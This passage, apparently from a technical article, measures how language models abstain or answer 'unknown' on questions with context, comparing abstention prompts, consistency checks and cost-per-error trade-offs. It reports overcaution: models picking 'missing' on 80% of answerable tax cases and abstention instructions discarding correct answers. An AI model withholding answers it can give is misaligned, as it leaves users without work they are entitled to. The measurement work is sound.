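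The program ignored the label "missing", which the models chose on 80% of clean cases, even though all of these cases have a correct answer. The models cited facts that a strict tax adviser might ask for, such as itemised deductions or whether the taxpayer is blind. If the program had also abstained on "missing", it would have blocked most of the correct answers. Developers should measure how often a label appears on answerable questions before letting it trigger an abstention.

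Comparing repeated answers was a weaker check. For the four most accurate models, abstaining whenever three attempts at a case disagreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and flagged 3% to 14% of the clean cases. Most of the models ran at a temperature of zero, so more varied attempts might have caught more contradictions.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) also treats disagreement between a model's direct answer and its step-by-step answer as a reason to abstain. But when one answer is "unknown" and the other is 20%, it makes more sense to check how the model derived the 20% than to abstain.

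### Abstention prompts in small models

The simplest intervention is a sentence that tells the model to abstain if the context is insufficient. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* measured the drawbacks of this instruction in three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions and three types of context. The supportive context had five passages that included the answer. The degraded context replaced two of those passages with irrelevant ones but kept the answer. The misleading context added a false answer to a passage and removed the true answer.

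| Method | Supportive: answered | Degraded: needless abstentions | Misleading: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 91.7% | 2.2% | 58.2% |
| Told to abstain if insufficient | 79.3% | 8.7% | 41.6% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 78.5% | 11.5% | 37.8% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 33.4% | 55.7% | 13.3% |
| Check passages against an answer from memory | 54.7% | 51.4% | 14.0% |

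The middle column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from supportive passages. The instruction raised needless abstention on these questions from 2.2% to 8.7%. With fully supportive passages, it turned 378 answers into abstentions, and about 173 of those answers (45.8%) had been correct.

The instruction was also largely unnecessary for its main purpose, which is to stop models from answering when no passage contains the answer. Without it, the models answered less than 4% of such questions in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7% without the instruction and 1.0% with it. A developer can check whether a model needs the instruction by first running the prompt without it.

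Reasoning about sufficiency raised needless abstention in this study, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it in the test by Min and colleagues. The models and tasks differ too much to tell why. Both checks against memory called the model a second time without the passages and looked for a conflict. They blocked most of the misleading answers but discarded 31% to 50% of the correct ones, even when the passages were good. The study presents them as diagnostic tools, not as methods to deploy.

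### Choosing a method by the cost of each error

The published counts allow a rough comparison. The last column gives the penalty for a wrong answer at which each change is worth making, with every "unknown" scored as 0.

| Change | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Worth making if the price is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-and-negation procedure, GPT-5.2 | +9 | −2 | Anything |
| Same procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +22 | +12 | Below 1.8 |
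| Abstention instruction, small models with supportive passages | −173 | −205 | Above 0.8 |
| Contradiction check, GPT-5 mini, per 100 cases | −4.8 | −3.8 | Above 1.3 |

The last row assumes that 5% of cases contain a contradiction. If only 1% do, the penalty has to exceed 6.6. Claude's result also depends on the share of puzzles that had an answer, which was about two-thirds. If nine in ten had one, the procedure would be worth using up to a penalty of about 3.8. These figures leave out the cost of the extra calls, and the first two are based on small changes in a set of 204 puzzles.

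For a sales manager who wants quick estimates, unanswered questions account for a large part of the total harm. A sensible set-up lets the model reason, leaves out the general warning to abstain, and checks every "unknown" answer again. If the second check produces a figure, the manager sees it with its inputs.

A wrong figure in accounting or tax work can cost far more than a missing one. The second look is still useful there, but the program should accept its result only if the code runs and every input matches a cell in the evidence. A contradiction check should be added if the model rarely reports contradictions where there are none. Selective answering suits organisations that have a few hundred questions with known answers, because they can use them to set the threshold according to what an error costs them. If wrong answers and unjustified "unknown" answers are both expensive, a person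 should review the cases where the first reply and the second look disagree.
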